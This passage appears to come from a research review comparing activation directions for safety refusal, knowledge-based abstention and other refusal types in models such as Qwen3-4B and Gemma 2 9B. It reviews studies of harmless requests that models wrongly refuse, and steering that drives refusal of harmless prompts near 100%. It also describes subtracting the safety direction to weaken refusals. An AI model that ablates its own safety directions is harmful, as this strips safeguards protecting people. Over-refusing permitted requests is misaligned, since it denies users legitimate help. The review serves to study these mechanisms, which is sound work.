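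A comparison of training gradients avoids part of this problem. A gradient gives the change in a model's weights that would most quickly improve its performance on a goal. *AbstentionOPSD* found a cosine of −0.03 between the gradients for learning to abstain and for safety refusal in Qwen3-4B, so a small training step towards one goal should have little effect on the other. Training the model to abstain also did not appear to weaken its safety refusals. Afterwards, it refused 98.4% of harmful requests in a test set, up from 93.8%, and none of the harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

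### Matched pairs for three causes

Itai and colleagues' template pairs should keep most unrelated differences out of the directions. They made each pair by having a language model find the phrase in a question that determined whether to answer it, then replace that phrase with one that had the opposite effect. To make a question ambiguous, the model either deleted a qualifier or substituted a name that several things share.

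After automatic checks, 1,199 matched pairs remained for ambiguity, 767 for missing knowledge and 377 for harm. For all three causes, directions built from these pairs changed abstention more than directions built from separately collected datasets. Itai and colleagues made the test questions in the same way as the matched pairs, which may explain part of this advantage.

The paired prompts also match much more closely for some causes of abstaining than for others. Removing "2006" from a question about *Casino Royale* leaves its subject unchanged, but replacing lock-picking with meal planning changes nearly everything except the form of the request. The harm direction may therefore still reflect a good deal of the difference in subject matter.

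In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions for the three causes of abstention had cosine similarities of 0.163 between ambiguity and knowledge, 0.190 between knowledge and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. These figures are less exact because Itai and colleagues took the directions from different layers. Steering along the knowledge or harm direction also changed abstention for the other two causes. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on questions about invented entities but not on harmful requests.

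In one case, when asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the unmodified model replied that it was unsure and did not recall any such character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it named an invented actress, so intervening on a safety direction produced an ordinary hallucination.

The cosines can't explain the asymmetric effects, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. The asymmetry may arise because some kinds of question are closer than others to the point at which the model changes its reply. The unmodified model abstained on every harmful request in the test. If it was far from answering those requests, a small push from the ambiguity direction would not change its replies to them, but could change its replies about invented entities. Measuring how strongly the model leans towards abstaining, as well as whether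 it abstains, would test this explanation.

### What a cosine of 0.19 means

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. A cosine of 0.19 is more than nine standard deviations from zero, and even 0.092 is more than four, so all three overlaps are larger than we would expect between random directions.

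The cosines are also small. The square of a cosine gives the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along the other, often called shared variance. For a cosine of 0.19, this share is 0.19² = 3.6%, and the remaining 96.4% is perpendicular. But the effect of steering depends on the cosine itself. Moving an activation 10 units along one direction also moves it 1.9 units along the other, which could change a reply that was already close to the threshold. Steering along one direction can therefore affect the behaviour linked to the other, even when the two directions are mostly separate.

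The random baseline makes an overlap look more significant than it is, because it assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, often because of topic, format or sentence structure. Two unrelated contrasts will both tend to pick up these differences. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the cosine between two unrelated differences has a standard deviation of roughly

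$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

With equal variance in all 2,560 dimensions, this gives 0.02. If 25 dimensions held all the variance in equal shares, it would give 0.2, and a cosine of 0.19 would be unremarkable. Real models lie between these extremes.

Du and Hu compared the impossibility and safety directions in the full activation space and found an average cosine of 0.240 and a maximum of 0.781. After they removed the 100 directions along which answerable prompts varied most, the average fell to 0.097. On average, the removed directions accounted for 81% of the original cosine, so most of the apparent overlap came from ways in which answerable prompts differ from one another. The correction could be too strict, since it would also remove any shared abstention signal along those 100 directions.

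Noise, by contrast, makes cosines too low. Suppose two true directions have a cosine of 0.4, but each estimate contains an unrelated error as long as the true vector. Each estimate has a cosine of 0.71 with its own true direction, so the measured cosine between the estimates is 0.4 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.2. Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs, so some shrinkage is likely. Computing a direction from each half of the pairs and comparing the two would show how much.

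A fairer baseline would keep the matched pairs but randomly swap which question in each pair is labeled as calling for abstention. Directions computed after these swaps would still reflect variation between prompts, but not the cause of abstention. An overlap well above that baseline would be much better evidence of a shared signal than an overlap nine standard deviations from that of a random vector.

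### A large overlap between two kinds of refusal

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found far more overlap than Aaliyan or Itai and colleagues did. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts with similar wording. An example in their instructions for generating the prompts asks for four phone numbers:

| | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
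|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in an invented novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

They kept a group only if all six models refused both prompts on the left and answered both on the right. The models were three chat models and a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal. In each model, one difference in means gave a direction for knowledge and another gave a direction for safety. At the layer where the two directions overlapped most, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.699 to 0.794 across models.

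Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction, halfway between the two. This figure adds no evidence, because it follows from the cosine $c$:

$$\text{common part} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}.$$

A cosine of 0.794 gives 0.95 on this scale, and a cosine of 0.699 gives 0.92. Two perpendicular directions would still give 0.71, so a high value is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

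The prompts may have contributed to the overlap. In the example, both refused prompts concern an individual and both answered prompts concern an institution. This may be common, because the instructions for writing the answerable versions recommended public institutions for both knowledge and safety. The two directions would then share a difference between people and institutions that is unrelated to refusing. Son and colleagues checked that similar wording alone could not explain the overlap, but they compared refused prompts only with each other and answered prompts only with each other. Their check would therefore not detect a change from individuals to institutions that occurs in both the knowledge and the safety pairs.

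The knowledge prompts also cover sensitive topics such as forged documents and account access, so a model might decline to help with an invented person's account because the request looks improper rather than because the person doesn't exist. The final check on the models' behaviour required a refusal but not a particular reason. One could address this by sorting the replies by stated reason and recomputing the knowledge direction from those that mention missing information.

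Their permutation test does not help establish the overlap either. It randomly exchanges the knowledge and safety labels within the "refused" and "answered" groups and recomputes the cosine. But mixing the two kinds of refusal makes their averages more alike, so the shuffled cosines should usually be higher than the real one, even when the overlap is strong. Exchanging the "refused" and "answered" labels would be a better test.

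Son and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. In support, they found that the common direction promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses words such as "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They also found that knowledge and safety diverged sharply near the output. That divergence may be partly an effect of scale, because they did not adjust for the length of the difference vectors, and activations usually grow as they pass through a network.

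### Directions for unanswerable questions

Some of the reasons a question can be unanswerable seem to share a direction. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question whose answer might not be in it. They computed several candidate directions and kept the one that, when added, most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

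When Lavi and colleagues added the chosen direction, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it, the rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. Adding the direction almost erased the difference between the two rates, so at that strength it made the models abstain in general rather than notice missing information better.

The direction transferred well as a detector. When Lavi and colleagues applied it to a dataset other than the one it came from, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7.4 points on average, compared with 30.2 points for a trained classifier. After they adjusted the cut-off for each new dataset, it also worked fairly well on questions that are subjective or have no settled answer, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 71 to 79. On questions with false assumptions, the scores were only 59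 to 62.

Son and colleagues also found that their safety probes separated refused from answered knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, while their knowledge probes reached only 58% to 63% on safety prompts. They infer that safety refusal depends more heavily on the shared component. But the gap could also come from misplaced cut-offs, since a probe that ranks prompts correctly can still score near 50% if its cut-off is in the wrong place. Comparing AUROCs, which do not depend on a cut-off, would show whether the gap lies in the probes' directions.

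Lim and colleagues combined the directions for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises into one. Adding it made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of the trivia questions they had previously answered, although none of the three directions came from trivia. The resulting replies differed from safety refusals. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 with the combined direction added replied that there was no record of any such person. When Lim and colleagues added the safety direction instead, it replied, "I can't provide information on that."

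The first reply shows a problem with the measure. Cleopatra is the correct answer, so the steered model made a false claim rather than withholding one. The study counts rejecting a premise as abstention, which is reasonable when the premise is wrong, but rejecting the premise of an answerable question is closer to hallucination.

The combined direction was only partly aligned with the safety direction, yet reversing the combined direction also weakened safety refusal. The two behaviours are therefore distinct but not independent, so a developer who edits a model to abstain less on harmless questions should also check how it handles harmful ones.

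### Eleven directions with one main effect

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of prompts that models may decline. These included harmful requests, requests for professional advice, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, prompts that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for any two categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

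Part of this overlap may come from the way the directions were built. Ten of the 11 used the same pool of harmless prompts as their comparison. Let $a$ and $b$ be the averages for two categories and $c$ the average for the harmless pool, all measured from a common centre. Even if the three vectors have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, the cosine between $a - c$ and $b - c$ is

$$\frac{(a-c)\cdot(b-c)}{\lVert a-c\rVert\,\lVert b-c\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

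Cosines of about 0.5 can arise when the categories have nothing in common except that they differ from the same pool of harmless prompts. Giving each category its own harmless prompts would remove this effect.

The behavioural results are harder to dismiss. Joad and colleagues tested steering on a balanced set of prompts, half of which each model refused without steering. Adding almost any of the directions pushed refusal close to 100% for both harmful and harmless prompts. They describe the directions as acting like a single control knob. Any two effective directions will look the same near 100%, but the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was also similar at lower steering strengths. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B was an exception, with refusal staying at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

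The directions differed in the style of reply they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led it to say that it was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and safety directions produced warnings about harm or the law. A sparse autoencoder showed a similar pattern, with a core of features common to many categories and a larger number specific to one or a few.

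When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety-style refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Refusals in those categories seem to depend partly on the safety direction and partly on something else. Aaliyan did not find that abstaining for lack of knowledge depends on the safety direction, but the results do not necessarily conflict, because Joad and colleagues had no category for questions beyond a model's knowledge.

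### Why the studies disagree

The cosines differ enormously across the five studies that compared directions for different reasons to abstain.

| Study | Reasons compared | Cosine | Cosine squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Safety and missing knowledge | 0.049 (average) | 0.2% |
| Du and Hu | Safety and impossible tasks | 0.087 (average) | 0.8% |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm | 0.092 to 0.190 | 0.8% to 3.6% |
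| Joad and colleagues | 11 categories of refusal | 0.4 to 0.6 (typical) | 16% to 36% |
| Son and colleagues | Safety and missing knowledge | 0.699 to 0.794 (highest layer) | 49% to 63% |

The choice of model cannot explain this range. In Gemma 2 9B alone, Aaliyan found a cosine of 0.123, Joad and colleagues typically found 0.4 to 0.6, and Son and colleagues found 0.711. Son and colleagues report the layer with the greatest overlap, but that does not fully explain the difference either, because Aaliyan's highest value in any layer of Llama was 0.183.

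The contrast sets are a more likely explanation. Son and colleagues required every model to refuse one prompt in each pair and answer the other, so their directions capture the difference between refusing and answering as well as the reason for it. Itai and colleagues chose their pairs by the content of the question, regardless of how the model replied. If a model answers both an ambiguous question and its clear version, the difference between the two reflects ambiguity but not a decision to abstain.

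Similar wording in the replies may also explain some of the overlap. The measurements in all these studies can pick up whatever the model is preparing to write, just as the role vector may partly encode the letter E. Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds often open with the same apology, which would raise the cosine between their directions. Models rarely apologize when a maths problem is impossible. Du and Hu checked 50 replies for each model and subject and found no plain refusals. Itai and colleagues mostly used a mode in which Qwen3-4B writes out its reasoning before replying, so it was not yet about to apologize at the end of the prompt. Requiring every reply to begin with the same neutral phrase would show how much of the overlap comes from shared wording.

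The outcome measure can also change the conclusion. Du and Hu's steering had large effects when they counted any reply that acknowledged the task was invalid. When they counted only explicit refusals, the effect was at most 5 points in 47 of the 48 conditions they could measure. Searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot" would have made the impossibility direction appear to do almost nothing.

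### A common output stage

Separate causes could still lead to one decision. Suppose one unit detects ambiguity, another detects an unfamiliar name, and a later layer makes the model abstain when the sum of their activations exceeds 3. The directions for the two causes are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but adding 4 to either unit makes the model abstain. Without the ambiguity unit, the model would still abstain on unfamiliar names. An experimenter who measured activations after the sum would instead find the same direction for both causes, with a cosine of 1.

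This arrangement would explain why prompts chosen by content give low cosines, why prompts chosen by the model's replies give high ones, and why steering along many different directions raises the same refusal rate. It would also fit the evidence that largely different sets of weights can produce refusal in the same model.

Several partly overlapping routes to abstention would fit the removal experiments better than either a single output stage for every cause or complete separation. If the safety direction were a single output stage, removing it should have reduced knowledge-based abstention in Aaliyan's experiment, and it did not. The direction might instead represent mostly the detection of harm, upstream of a common stage, but then removing it should not have affected Joad and colleagues' non-safety refusals, and more than half of them seem to have disappeared. The overlap in Son and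 colleagues' models also did not keep growing towards the output, as it should have if all the routes simply merged there.

A direct test would build two directions in the same model for each cause of abstaining. The first would come from comparing prompts with and without the cause while the type of reply stays the same, for example ambiguous and clear questions that the model answers. The second would come from comparing abstaining with answering while the cause stays the same, as Du and Hu did for impossible tasks. If separate detectors feed a common stage, the first direction should differ between causes and the second should be similar across them.

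For safety, the second comparison could use only harmless requests that sound dangerous, since models refuse some of these and answer others. The requests would all have to involve the same task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared 12 tasks, such as translation and message drafting, and found that wrongly refused requests clustered with other requests for the same task rather than with the harmful requests that the model refused. Pooling the tasks made the difference between refused and answered requests look much larger than it was within any one task.
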